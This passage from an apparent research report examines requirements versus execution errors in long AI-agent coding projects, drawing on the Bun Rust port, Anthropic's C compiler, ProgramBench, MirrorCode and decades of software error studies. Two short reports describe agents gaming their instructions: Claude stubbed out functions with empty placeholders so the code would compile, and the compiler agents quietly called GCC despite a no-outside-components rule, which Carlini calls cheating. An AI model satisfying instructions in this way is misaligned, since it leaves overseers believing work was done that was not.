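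The agents still made small requirements errors. When Sumner asked them to get all the parts of the program to compile, Claude took this to mean that it could replace the troublesome functions with empty placeholders, which satisfied the literal instruction because the compiler accepts them. Fixing this took a change to the prompt and a few hours of work. Within two minutes of starting the full translation, agents that shared one copy of the code were running commands that interfered with each other's work, because nobody had told them not to. Sumner could see both problems quickly, and the tests would have exposed missing functions later.

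After the merge, people found 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked in the old version and no longer did. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, the old program added a file to a list inside an `assert` statement, which Zig always runs. The closest Rust equivalent is left out of the released version of a program, so the step that added the file was left out too. This is an execution error because the old code made clear what should happen.

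The surviving errors don't refute the 53% in the formula, because a count of regressions can't include requirements errors. If the old program did the wrong thing and the new one does it too, nobody will report a regression. Sumner's team copied at least one such mistake, a faulty limit on a list of file names, which became reachable only because the port had also made part of the list too small. Bun's next version also fixes 128 bugs present in the last Zig version, from crashes to miscoloured help text, and a perfect copy would have kept all of them. The old program, treated as a specification, therefore had many more known errors than the port introduced.

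The tests were also sometimes wrong. One gave Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and required an error message, because the old version could not handle that depth. The Rust version uses less memory for this, so it read the file successfully and failed the test.

Sumner's account allows a rough estimate of how many mistakes the tests caught. When the full suite first ran on Bun's servers, 972 test files failed. If each failure came from a separate mistake, the tests caught about 98% of the 991 known mistakes, which include the 19 known regressions that they missed. The true share could be different because one mistake can break many files, one file can fail because of several mistakes, and some regressions may still be unknown.

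The port also fits the human-time formula poorly. Three engineer-years are roughly 6,000 hours, so a three-hour conversation would be 0.05% of the unaided work. Sumner monitored the agents for most of the 11 days. If he worked ten hours a day, the conversation would be under 3% of his time. That share is more than fifty times larger but still small, because most of the remaining human work was supervision. The conversation was also mostly about how to write the code rather than what it should do. People had done the requirements work over the five years since Sumner wrote Bun's first line, whenever they decided what the program should do and wrote a test for it.

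It isn't clear that the port was a three-year task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could do them in parallel. Translating 1,448 files one by one is partly like that. The remaining work was harder to split up, because the agents had to untangle circular dependencies between parts of the program, which produced about 16,000 compiler errors, and then make everything run together.

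### Anthropic's C compiler

In early 2026, Anthropic's Nicholas Carlini had a team of agents write a C compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions a processor can run. The agents had no old code to translate. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* reports that 16 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 produced 100,000 lines of Rust in two weeks for just under $20,000. The compiler can build a working version of the Linux operating system for three types of processor.

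Carlini's specification was short. He wanted a compiler written from scratch, without outside components, that was compatible with the established compiler GCC, could compile Linux, optimised its output and supported several kinds of processor. He named one internal design feature and left the rest open. But compatibility with GCC implies an enormous amount of detail. People have spent decades building test suites for C compilers, and if a program behaves differently when compiled with GCC, the new compiler is likely to be wrong.

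Carlini also used GCC to divide the debugging among agents that were stuck on the same problem. Linux either starts or it doesn't, so all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting each other's fixes. He wrote a harness that compiled a random selection of Linux's files with the new compiler and the rest, which was most of them, with GCC. If Linux worked, the bug was not in the files the new compiler had handled. If it failed, the harness could give more of those files back to GCC to narrow the search. Each agent could then look for a different bug in different files.

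The agents also chose their own priorities without a coordinator, and in most cases each picked the next most obvious problem. This worked because every test eventually had to pass, so the order mainly affected the speed of the work. An agent building the director's reporting system can't safely choose its own priorities if the money may run out before it finishes.

Most of the errors left at the end were execution errors. One small part of the startup code for ordinary PC processors must fit into 32 kilobytes, but the agents' version took over 60 kilobytes, so their compiler calls GCC for that part. The compiler would pass a test that only checked whether Linux starts, but Carlini had asked for no outside components and describes the use of GCC as cheating. Near the end, new features frequently broke old ones, so b was probably above 1 for this project, and the assumption that repairs cause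 no new errors did not hold.

The new compiler produces slower programs with all its optimisations on than GCC does with all its optimisations off. The requirement that it be "optimising" sets no minimum speed, but a sharper requirement would probably not have helped much. Carlini had assigned one agent to the efficiency of the output and had tried hard to fix several of the remaining faults, and he thinks the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. No outside users had tried to rely on the compiler, and users are the people most likely to discover a missing requirement.

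Carlini says that most of his effort went into the tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. He warns that if the check is not nearly perfect, Claude will solve the wrong problem. This report defines a test suite as part of the specification, so his test-writing counts as requirements work, and the requirements share of his time was very high. Counting test-writing as verification would give a low share for the same two weeks. The compiler engineer Chris Lattner reviews the code in *The Claude C Compiler* (2026). In Willison's summary, Lattner concludes that design and stewardship matter more once machines do the implementation. That is plausible as a claim about human time, but it doesn't imply that a larger share of the mistakes are design mistakes.

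### Rebuilding an existing program

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) and Epoch AI's *MirrorCode*, developed with METR, turn this kind of project into a standard test. Both benchmarks give an agent a finished program that it can run but whose source code it can't read. The agent has to write a new program that behaves the same way.

| | ProgramBench | MirrorCode |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | 200, including FFmpeg and SQLite | 25, from Unix utilities to interpreters |
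| What the agent can consult | The program and its documentation | The program, its documentation and example tests |
| Limit per attempt | 1,000 steps and 6 hours | 10 billion tokens and 7 days on the current leaderboard |
| Success | Passes every hidden test | Passes every test, including hidden ones |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% of programs | 56% at launch, according to The Decoder |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the best score on both benchmarks. On ProgramBench it passed at least 95% of the tests for 3% of the programs. The gap between the two results can't come from vague requirements, since in both the agent can check any behaviour by running the original program. MirrorCode spends far more on each attempt and lets the agent run the example tests as it works, while ProgramBench keeps its tests hidden throughout. In one of Epoch AI's runs, Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a biology toolkit of about 16,000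 lines, in 14 hours for $251, and its version passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. Another run lasted 19 days. Models may have seen some of the original code in training, although Epoch AI found that they rebuilt some programs they showed no sign of remembering and failed on others they seemed to remember.

Epoch AI describes the program, its documentation and the example tests as a precise specification. Yang and colleagues compare running the program to asking a product manager what should happen when a user does a certain thing. The agent must decide which questions to ask and in what order, so the task includes some of the work of finding out requirements. But the program has an output for every input, gives the same output each time, and will not be revised later. Under this report's definitions, an agent that guesses the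 effect of an unusual option instead of trying it has made an execution error, because it could have looked up the correct behaviour. Failing to ask a human manager would be a requirements error.

Yang and colleagues also emphasise how many decisions they leave to the agent. It chooses the programming language, code structure and data storage, and the tests accept any choice that produces the right output. The models often wrote a single huge file, unlike the human developers. The open-source maintainers in METR's study would probably object to that, but it doesn't affect the score. So the agent can hardly get any of these decisions wrong except by breaking the program's behaviour.

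### Why long benchmarks leave few decisions open

To score a task automatically, a benchmark's builders need a test that accepts every acceptable result. Ten open decisions with two acceptable answers each allow 1,024 different results. The builders can settle the decisions in the instructions, borrow the answers from an existing program, or test only what all good results have in common. Each of these choices removes requirements errors from the score. Builders probably have the most reason to make them on long tasks, which would otherwise have the most open decisions and need the most tests. Borrowing answers also takes little work. ProgramBench needs only a public project that produces a working program, and its median task comes with 770 automatically written tests.

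Other long benchmarks follow the same pattern. *SWE-Marathon-Ext* (Chauhan, Varia and colleagues, 2026) describes the earlier SWE-Marathon, whose 20 long tasks consist of reproducing libraries, cloning applications and speeding up algorithms. The original library or application defines the requirements for a copy, and speed is easy to measure.

METR acknowledges that its time-horizon suite, the best-known measure of the length of tasks AI can do, has the same bias. The suite's tasks are self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can evaluate, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* makes this one of its main objections to using the suite to predict what AI will do in the wider world.

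In Kwa and colleagues' original results, success still fell steadily as tasks got longer, and length explained about 83% of the variation in the average success rate. Since the instructions left little to decide, most of that decline must have come from execution. Kwa and colleagues also read 63 failed runs by two early models, GPT-4 and o1, and sorted them into poor planning or tool choice, faulty reasoning, giving up too early, repeating failed actions, and "other". None of the named categories covers misread requirements, and only two runs were classed as "other". A suite like this can therefore help estimate *b* but provides almost no information about *a*.

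Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel or its environment changes, and found that models did worse on messier tasks of the same length. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half and argues that METR should have made this its headline result. But models improved at a similar rate on both halves, so messiness made tasks harder without stopping progress. The data end in early 2025, and several of the factors, such as limited resources, have little to do with requirements.

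Training adds to the effect of benchmark design. Developers train models on tasks that a program can grade, as METR's January note points out, so models should improve fastest on tasks whose requirements are already written down. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicted in 2026 that by the end of the year AI would succeed half the time on software tasks that take people years or even decades, provided they are easy to check and need few new ideas. If that is roughly right, execution errors will become rarer on tasks of every length, and requirements errors will make up a larger share of the errors that remain. A graph of failures by year could then show that share rising because models improved, even if it didn't depend on task length.

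People choose real projects in a similar way. Sumner ported a program with a million checks, and Carlini picked a product that the world has been testing for decades. Both successes are informative about execution over long stretches of work, but neither project tested whether agents can find out what somebody needs over the same stretch. METR's suite also has no tasks in which an agent talks with a person over several turns. In a note, METR asks whether an AI with a three-year time horizon could replace a person on a three-year project if it got the same feedback from a manager, or could even do the whole job independently. METR concludes that the question has no right answer yet.

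## Requirements errors in small and large software projects

Engineers have compared the errors in small and large software projects since at least the 1970s. These comparisons are the oldest evidence that requirements errors make up a larger share of errors as the work grows. The best-known summary is by Steve McConnell, author of the programming handbook *Code Complete*. His figures show a clear trend, but they combine requirements errors and design mistakes in one category.

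### Construction errors by project size

McConnell uses "construction" to mean detailed design, coding, testing individual parts and debugging. The table combines approximate figures from McConnell's *Who Cares About Software Construction?* (1996) and *Less is More* (1997).

| Project | Construction's share of errors | Construction's share of effort |
|---|---|---|
| Small | about 75% | up to 80% |
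| Medium | 50–75% | about 50% |
| Large | 50–75% (1996 article), about 50% (1997 article) | about a quarter on very large projects |

Errors in requirements and architecture make up the rest, so their combined share rises from about 25% to as much as 50%. There is about one such error for every three construction errors in a small project, and up to one for each construction error in a large project. Errors in requirements and architecture therefore grow faster than construction errors as projects get larger. McConnell doesn't claim that this always happens. A chart caption in *Code Complete*, which appears in O'Reilly's *Effect of Project Size on Errors*, cites Boehm (1981), Grady (1987) and Jones (1998) for the trend but says of errors in larger projects, "Sometimes they still come primarily from construction".

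On very large projects, architecture, integration, system testing and construction each take about the same amount of work. McConnell left requirements out of this comparison because the time a team spends on them isn't necessarily related to the time it spends implementing them, so his figures can't show whether requirements take a growing share of people's time.

This also weakens his explanation for the trend in errors. He assumes that large projects spend a larger share of their time on requirements and architecture, and so have more opportunity to make mistakes there. That may be true of architecture, but he gives no figures for the time spent on requirements. Extra time on requirements could also prevent errors, if the team spends it asking users what they need.

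### How the data were gathered

According to *Less is More*, the 75% for small projects comes from a technical report that Capers Jones wrote at IBM in January 1977. McConnell's 1996 article cites a 1986 book by Jones. Neither article says how many projects the figures cover.

Jones later collected far more data. In *Variations in Software Development Practices*, Jones (2003) reports that his firm, Software Productivity Research, had gathered information on about 12,000 projects since 1984, mainly while assessing and benchmarking them. Outsiders cannot easily check data collected this way, and they cannot reclassify the original error reports to count requirements errors separately.

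Large projects also keep different records. Jones checked which of 25 standard activities, such as design reviews and system testing, each project carried out. He measured size in function points, which count what a program does for its users and are very roughly 100 lines of code each. Projects of 10 function points typically included 5 of the activities, and projects of 10,000 included 22. If a programmer on a two-person project misunderstands the customer, a phone call may settle it without a written record. On a large project, the same misunderstanding may go into a formal defect report. Some of the rise in requirements errors could therefore be a rise in the number recorded.

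### Requirements errors counted separately

Perry and Stieg (1992), in *Software Faults in Evolving a Large, Real-Time System*, treated requirements and design as separate categories. They surveyed the engineers who had handled fault reports for one release of an AT&T system of at least a million lines. Many reports were duplicates, problems with the test equipment or not faults at all. The rest of the table covers the 33.7% of reports that originated in requirements, design or coding.

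| Where the fault originated | Share of all reports | Share of these three |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 4.9% | 15% |
| Architecture and design | 10.6% | 31% |
| Coding | 18.2% | 54% |

Requirements and design faults together make up 46%, close to McConnell's figure for large projects, but requirements faults are only a third of that. McConnell also counts detailed design as construction, so some of the design faults would be construction faults under his definition.

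Perry and Stieg then asked what had caused the design and coding faults. Engineers blamed incomplete or omitted requirements for 5.4% of them and ambiguous requirements for another 2.0%. Adding these to the faults that came directly from requirements raises the requirements share from 15% to about 21%. The engineers attributed a further 17.8% of the design and coding faults to not knowing something they hadn't realised they needed to know. If all of those were requirements errors, the share would be about 36%.

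These figures have several weaknesses. About two-thirds of the questionnaires came back, and the engineers answered from memory up to nine months after fixing a fault. AT&T tracked faults only from the testing phase onwards, so the survey missed requirements errors that people had already resolved informally. The survey also covers only one system, so it can't show whether requirements errors become more or less common as projects grow.

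Ganssle's *Requirements Defects*, a column on embedded software, gives figures for requirements errors alone at different project sizes. They come from one of Jones's later books and are converted at 100 lines of code per function point.

| | 10,000 lines | 1 million lines |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements defects | 75 | over 10,000 |
| Requirements defects that reach users | 8 | 2,000 |
| Growth in requirements per month | 1% | 1.25% |
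| Growth over the whole project | about 225 lines | almost 300,000 lines |

The larger program is 100 times the size of the smaller one and has at least 133 times as many requirements defects, so these defects grew slightly faster than size. If they made up 10% of all errors in the small program, and all other errors grew in proportion to size, they would make up about 13% of errors in the large program. That is a much smaller rise than the doubling in McConnell's combined category, so design mistakes may be responsible for much of his trend.

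The defects that reach users grew much faster, by a factor of 250. About 11% of the requirements defects get through in the small program, and up to 20% in the large one. By these figures, size has a larger effect on the number of requirements errors left after checking than on the number made. Jones warns that his data have huge standard deviations, and Ganssle adds that embedded projects have only about a fifth as many of these defects, so the exact factors are not very reliable.

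### Voyager and Galileo

In a 1993 paper, Robyn Lutz of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory traced 87 errors in the software of the Voyager spacecraft and 122 in that of Galileo back to their causes. All had potentially significant or catastrophic effects. Engineers had found them during integration and system testing, after earlier checks had missed them. A blog post with the paper's title, *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (2017), summarises her results.

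For each error, Lutz looked for the fault in the program, the human mistake behind it and the weakness in the process that allowed the mistake. In 52% of the Voyager errors (about 45) and 47% of the Galileo errors (about 57), the software had the required function but performed it incorrectly. In other cases, the software left out a necessary operation, such as checking whether an input was reasonable, or used a wrong value for a limit. The main cause of these faults was that someone failed to recognise or understand a requirement.

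Missing requirements contributed to nearly half of the errors of this kind. Not all of the others count as requirements errors here, because an engineer who misunderstands a clearly written requirement has made an execution error. Still, requirements were a much more prominent cause than in the AT&T survey. One likely reason is that Lutz studied dangerous errors, while Perry and Stieg counted faults of every severity. Lutz found that errors unrelated to safety more often came from design.

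The most harmful errors are not always requirements errors. McConnell cites Gerald Weinberg's report that the three most expensive programming errors known in the early 1980s each cost hundreds of millions of dollars and were each a mistake in a single line of code.

### Errors per line of code

McConnell also maintains that large projects have more errors per line than small ones. But QSM, a company that sells software estimation tools, looked at 100 recent IT projects in *Finding Defects Efficiently* and found that the average number of errors per thousand lines fell as projects got larger.

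QSM contrasts this with an analysis of Eclipse, a large collection of Java programs, in which the largest 20% of programs contained over 60% of the bugs. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the largest programs may also contain over 60% of the code, in which case their bug density would be no higher than average. QSM also points out that its data cover whole projects, while the Eclipse programs are parts of a larger product.

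Even if QSM is right about density, requirements errors could still make up a larger share of the errors in large projects. Suppose a small project has 10 errors per thousand lines, of which 7.5 come from construction and 2.5 from requirements or architecture, while a large project has 6 per thousand, with 3 of each kind. The large project's density is 40% lower, but its share of errors from requirements and architecture is 50% rather than 25%. QSM's sample would therefore contradict McConnell's claim about density but not his claim about the mix of errors.

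### Does a late fix cost more?

In 1976 Boehm argued that an error costs more to fix the later it is found. TechWell's *What Does It Really Cost to Fix a Software Defect?* (2013) recounts how his curve of rising costs spread through the profession, and how a flatter curve for smaller projects was added later. Los Techies' *Notes on defects* (2007) lists a widely repeated form of the claim, that fixing a problem after delivery often costs 100 times as much as fixing it during requirements and design. If so, requirements errors would take up far more human time than their number suggests, because they are made first and can go unnoticed the longest.

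McConnell explains in O'Reilly's *When to Do Quality Assurance* that one requirements fault can lead to several design faults, each of which can lead to many faults in the code. If the sales director's system assumes that a customer never changes region, that assumption may end up in the database, the charts and the tests.

Menzies and colleagues looked for the evidence behind the claim. According to Chuniversiteit, a website that summarises software research, they traced nearly every citation to the 1976 report. They found only nine sources with actual evidence that costs grow exponentially, four of them related to that report. They then examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and found that resolving an issue in a later phase did not take consistently or substantially more effort than resolving it soon after it arose.

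All 171 projects used the Team Software Process, in which developers keep detailed records of their work. Teams that work this carefully may catch a wrong requirement before much depends on it. Menzies and colleagues suggest that the effect may still occur in certain kinds of projects. Their result is a good reason to distrust a general factor of 100, but it doesn't show that late requirements errors are easy to fix.

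In the AT&T survey, a design or coding fault caused by incomplete requirements took about 7 days to fix on average, compared with about 4 days for faults with no stated cause, based on Perry and Stieg's approximate times. Requirements errors would then take up a somewhat larger share of fixing time than of faults, but the difference would be far less than a hundredfold. Perry and Stieg say that AT&T's own cost data agreed with Boehm's, but they don't publish those data.

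### What carries over to AI agents

The proportions in these studies depend on how often human programmers make coding mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a fifth as many construction errors as people do and the same number of other errors. On a small project where people would make 75 construction errors and 25 others, the agent would make 15 and 25, so the other errors would rise from 25% to 63% of the total. On a large project, 50 and 50 would become 10 and 50, and the share of other errors would rise from 50% to 83%. The difference between small and large projects would shrink slightly, from 25 to 21 percentage points. McConnell's percentages therefore can't be used to forecast agents' errors, although the reasons behind them might still apply.

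One of those reasons, that a large program has to serve people with different interests, has little to do with who writes the code. Belady and Lehman called a program large if it reflects a variety of human interests and activities, which puts it beyond the grasp of any one person. The director's five-year reporting system has to serve the sales, finance and legal departments. An agent that can hold the whole program in memory still has to find out what each department wants.

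McConnell points out that a development team of n people has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so 5 people have 10 and 50 people have 1,225. Any pair can misunderstand each other, and one agent doing the work of 50 programmers removes nearly all of these pairs. Using several agents brings some back, as Sumner found when his copies of Claude interfered with one another. But the misunderstandings behind Lutz's interface faults were overwhelmingly between teams, often between software developers and the systems engineers who knew the rest of the spacecraft. An agent that replaces the developers still depends on what those engineers tell it or write down.

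Agents also shorten projects, which leaves less time for needs to change. In Jones's figures, requirements grow at nearly the same monthly rate in small and large projects. The totals differ so much because the rates imply that the small project lasts a little over two months and the large one about two years. If agents could build the million-line program in 11 days, the time Sumner needed to port Bun, requirements growing at 1.25% a month would add fewer than 5,000 lines, compared with almost 300,000 over about two years.

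Some of that growth would still happen, but later. Over two years, people see early versions and notice what they forgot to ask for, but 11 days gives them little chance to do so. Lutz and Mikulski (2004), in *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, observe that engineers of complicated systems such as spacecraft keep discovering requirements after the system is in use. They had earlier studied changes to the requirements for the onboard software of seven spacecraft, all made after launch in response to unexpected events in flight.

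## Who decides what to build when an AI agent does the work

McConnell's and Jones's figures describe projects in which people both decided what to build and built it. Someone who gives a job to an AI agent can keep the decisions and hand over the building, or hand over some of each. Requirements errors often begin as wrong guesses about undecided questions, so it matters who makes those guesses. In 2026 Anthropic published two studies based on records of how people use Claude Code, its coding agent.

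### Planning and execution in 400,000 sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. In a typical session the user writes about four prompts, and after each one Claude reads files, changes code and runs commands until it stops. A language model listed the meaningful decisions in each transcript and attributed each one to the user or Claude. It also labelled each decision as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as done) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which programming language and commands to use).

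On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. For the sales report, choosing August through October would be a planning decision, and wording the database query would be an execution decision.

The 70% is people's share of planning decisions, which only partly overlap with requirements. "Which approach to take" includes design choices that the director would never notice, such as whether to calculate the totals overnight or on request. The programming language counts as execution, but it is a requirement if the company's technicians can maintain only one. The model also can't list decisions that leave no trace in the transcript. If Claude reads "third quarter" as July through September without mentioning it, the only sign may be a date inside a query. Claude's share of the planning decisions could therefore well be higher than 30%.

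Anthropic did not record whether the decisions were right. Claude's 30% could contain most of the wrong planning decisions or hardly any of them.

### More actions per prompt

Anthropic also counted how many actions Claude took after each prompt.

| Sessions | Claude's actions per prompt |
|---|---|
| All | about 10 |
| User makes over 80% of the execution decisions | about 8 |
| Claude makes over 80% of the planning decisions | about 16 |
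| User rated a novice at the task | about 5 |
| User rated an expert at the task | about 12 |

Claude works longest between prompts when it also decides what to do. If this holds for jobs that last days, agents will make many of the choices about what to build, and more of the requirements errors will come from agents guessing wrong.

But these figures don't show that handing over the planning causes longer unattended work, or the reverse. A request such as "make a website for my bakery" leaves most of the planning to Claude and needs many actions, so the kind of task could explain both. The two are also linked mechanically, because a user who writes few prompts has few chances to decide anything. And the 8 and the 16 aren't opposite ends of one scale, since one is for users who control execution and the other is for sessions where Claude controls planning.

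The last two rows suggest another way to get long stretches of work. Experts give more precise directions than novices, and Claude does more than twice as much per prompt for them. But most of that difference probably comes from the tasks and the people. When Anthropic controlled for the kind of work, its value, the month, the user's occupation and the model, each step on the five-point expertise scale added only 9% more actions. At that rate, going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add about 41%, while the raw figures differ by 140%. Anthropic doesn't report a similar adjustment for the figures of 8 and 16.

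Anthropic did not sort the sessions by task length, either, and sixteen actions may take only a few minutes. The study also leaves out sessions that run without a person at the keyboard. Anthropic says these make up a substantial share of use, and they probably include much of the longest unattended work.

### Knowing the subject

The model rated users' expertise by how precisely they framed their directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. The rating applies to the task at hand. In Anthropic's example, an accountant who has never used Python counts as an expert if she tells Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notices the month-end case it gets wrong.

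The next table compares sessions of the same kind, value, month and subject. "Verified success" means the user appears to have achieved their aim and the transcript contains hard evidence of it, such as passing tests, saved code or the user's explicit confirmation.

| Outcome | Novices | Higher ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Verified success | 15% | 28–33% (intermediate and above) |
| At least partial success | 77% | 91–92% (intermediate and above) |
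| Verified success after running into trouble | 4% | 15% (experts) |
| Abandoned after running into trouble | 19% | 5–7% (everyone else) |

Working in software mattered less. In sessions that produced code, people in software-related jobs reached verified success 34% of the time, and everyone else 29%. Managers did slightly better than software engineers, though Anthropic notes that managers may be more likely to say when they have got what they asked for.

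This fits the idea that knowing what is needed becomes the scarce skill once an agent can write the code. But the expertise and success ratings come from the same transcript, which weakens the evidence. A session that goes badly for other reasons, with Claude repeatedly correcting the user, will make the user look like a novice.

Work can also count as a verified success despite a requirements error. If a director thanks the agent for a July–September report, that counts as a verified success even if the report should have covered different months. Novices are presumably less likely to notice such a mistake, so the advantage of knowing the subject may be larger than the table shows.

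### Fewer debugging sessions

Over the seven months, the share of sessions spent mainly on fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%. This would be expected if agents made fewer execution errors, or repaired them before the user had to ask. But the share doesn't measure the number of errors, because people also use Claude Code to fix code that other people wrote, and the share can fall when other uses grow. If the total number of sessions doubled over the same period, debugging sessions would rise slightly, from 33 to 38 for every 100 sessions at the start. Anthropic's February study reports that the number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February alone.

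These figures don't show people spending the time they saved on deciding what they want. Operating software, which includes deploying and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21% of sessions, and writing and data analysis together rose from about 10% to 20%. Everything else, including building new software and planning changes, therefore fell from about 43% to 40%. Planning may have grown within that remainder, and some planning happens in every kind of session.

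### How often Claude stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) examined a sample of about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Users also interrupted more often as tasks became more complex, but the increase was smaller.

Accounts of the study differ on what happened "twice as often". The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* compares how often Claude asked questions on complex tasks and on simple ones. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, a forum post by Todor Kostov that reproduces Anthropic's list of findings, compares Claude's questions with users' interruptions on the most complex tasks. Anthropic made both comparisons, and the ratio is above two in each. A blog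 post by the software company Cosmic gives rates for the second comparison, with Claude asking in 16.4% of turns and users interrupting in 7.1%. If those rates are right, Claude asked in fewer than about 8% of turns on the simplest tasks and did not ask in about five out of six turns on the hardest.

Anthropic had Claude group the reasons for the pauses. These are the most common.

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
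|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or give it technical details it lacked | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to do the next step themselves | 7% |
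| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Only the 13% are clearly questions about a gap in the specification. A choice between approaches could be about design, such as which of two database layouts to use, or about requirements, such as whether "quarter" means fiscal or calendar quarter. Questions about requirements may therefore make up from 13% to about half of the stops. The table also combines simple and complex tasks, so it can't show whether questions about requirements are the ones that become more common as tasks get harder.

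Few users interrupted to change the requirements, but the median turn lasts about 45 seconds, which gives people much less time to change their minds than a project that runs for months.

An agent that asks twice as often on complex tasks may still not ask enough, because a complex task may contain ten times as many gaps as a simple one. Anthropic warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that product features, such as a mode for planning before acting, may affect how often it asks. In the benchmarks described earlier, how often agents asked varied widely with the model and the software around it.

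People supervise a smaller share of the steps in complex tasks than in simple ones. In programs that other companies build on Claude, a person was involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic says this is because approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Between August and December 2025, interventions by its own staff fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

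### Writing instructions for months of work

Most Claude Code sessions are far too short to show how people describe a project of several months. In *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 engineers, researchers and designers to describe projects of that length. The team works at Google DeepMind and recruited heavy users of AI agents from their own institution. Each participant chose a project and described it twice, once for a new human colleague and once for an AI, with 20 minutes for each version.

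The instructions averaged 346 words for the AI and 175 for a human colleague. Participants gave the colleague a general direction and left the method open. They constrained the AI more tightly, for example with output templates, lists of approved sources and points at which it had to stop and report. One participant, planning a home renovation, told the AI to consult the city's building and planning departments. He said he wouldn't hire a person who didn't know to go there.

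Many of the extra words therefore describe how to do the work. They may prevent some execution errors, but they don't help much if the writer is wrong about the goal. Detailed instructions can also add requirements errors, as when the student team demanded a database of exactly three files. Another participant worried about instructions with too little detail. He expected that an AI told to "use a database" would pick a powerful one that was very hard to maintain, while a colleague would work out that the project needed something simple.

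Some participants also pointed out that people often don't know clearly what they want when a project starts. They wanted an AI that would question them and help write the instructions. A longer specification can't solve this problem, because the writer hasn't thought of the missing requirement yet.

No AI carried out these instructions, so the study records what experienced users believed about AI when the latest models were Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 and GPT-5. Petridis and colleagues expect that people will need to give fewer step-by-step instructions as models get better at inferring intent, but will still need to communicate their goals, as they do with human colleagues.

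### Choosing which task is worth doing

One participant in that study, who was designing an assistant for script writers, said that choosing which requirements to build first is "where a lot of the value of a human comes in". He was choosing among the parts of one project, which is easier to check than choosing between projects.

Suppose the director's company can afford either the five-year reporting system or a repair of its order form, which customers often abandon halfway. An agent could build either one without error, but each project gets a specification only after someone has picked it, so the specification can't be used to check the choice. The company could set a goal such as higher revenue and measure it a year later, but other events that year would also affect revenue, and the company would never see the revenue from the project it didn't choose. Priorities within a task are easier,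 because the director can at least write down that the total comes before the charts.

In September 2026, two AI laboratories described who decides what to build. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI added that people still set its research priorities, choose which ideas to follow up, and make the decisions about scaling, pausing and deploying systems.

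OpenAI also sorted the output of its coding agents into the phases of AI research defined by Epoch AI. The first phase, "Decide", covers what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources. Agents' output grew in every category between January and August, but high-level planning was still a minimal fraction of the total. This is weak support for the claim about priorities, because OpenAI measured output in tokens, the fragments of words that models produce. Dropping a project takes one sentence and building it takes thousands of lines, so planning would be a small fraction of the tokens even if agents made every decision.

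People also still step in during the work. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these interventions corrected a misunderstanding about the aim and how many corrected a mistake in the code.

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "leads" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, by the company's own measure, published on 17 September. The scale runs from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, with full autonomy. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. The AI would identify the problem and work out what needed doing only at AL5, and Anthropic found no work at that level.

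Someone therefore still supplies the task in the 26% of its AI R&D work that Anthropic says Claude leads. That share could rise to 100% without Claude choosing any of the projects. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges the lack of a standard method and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI.

### Can models learn to choose?

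This division of labour may be temporary. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) says that Claude is still much weaker than people at choosing goals, but suggests that "research taste" may be another ability that AI lacks for a while and then acquires. Anthropic compares it with explaining why a joke is funny and solving riddles about language, which models used to fail at.

Some of the evidence concerns open-ended tasks, which have no clear specification and where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like. Claude's success rate on these tasks inside Anthropic reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to a Claude model that judged the sessions. In one case, an upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the responsible setting in about two hours with very little instruction. Claude had to work out how to find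 the cause, but everyone already knew the goal was to stop the crashes.

People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule for a research project that Anthropic's agents ran themselves, on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. In a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the worst and the best possible result. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work. Their result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so the score was an imperfect measure of what the company would want from the method.

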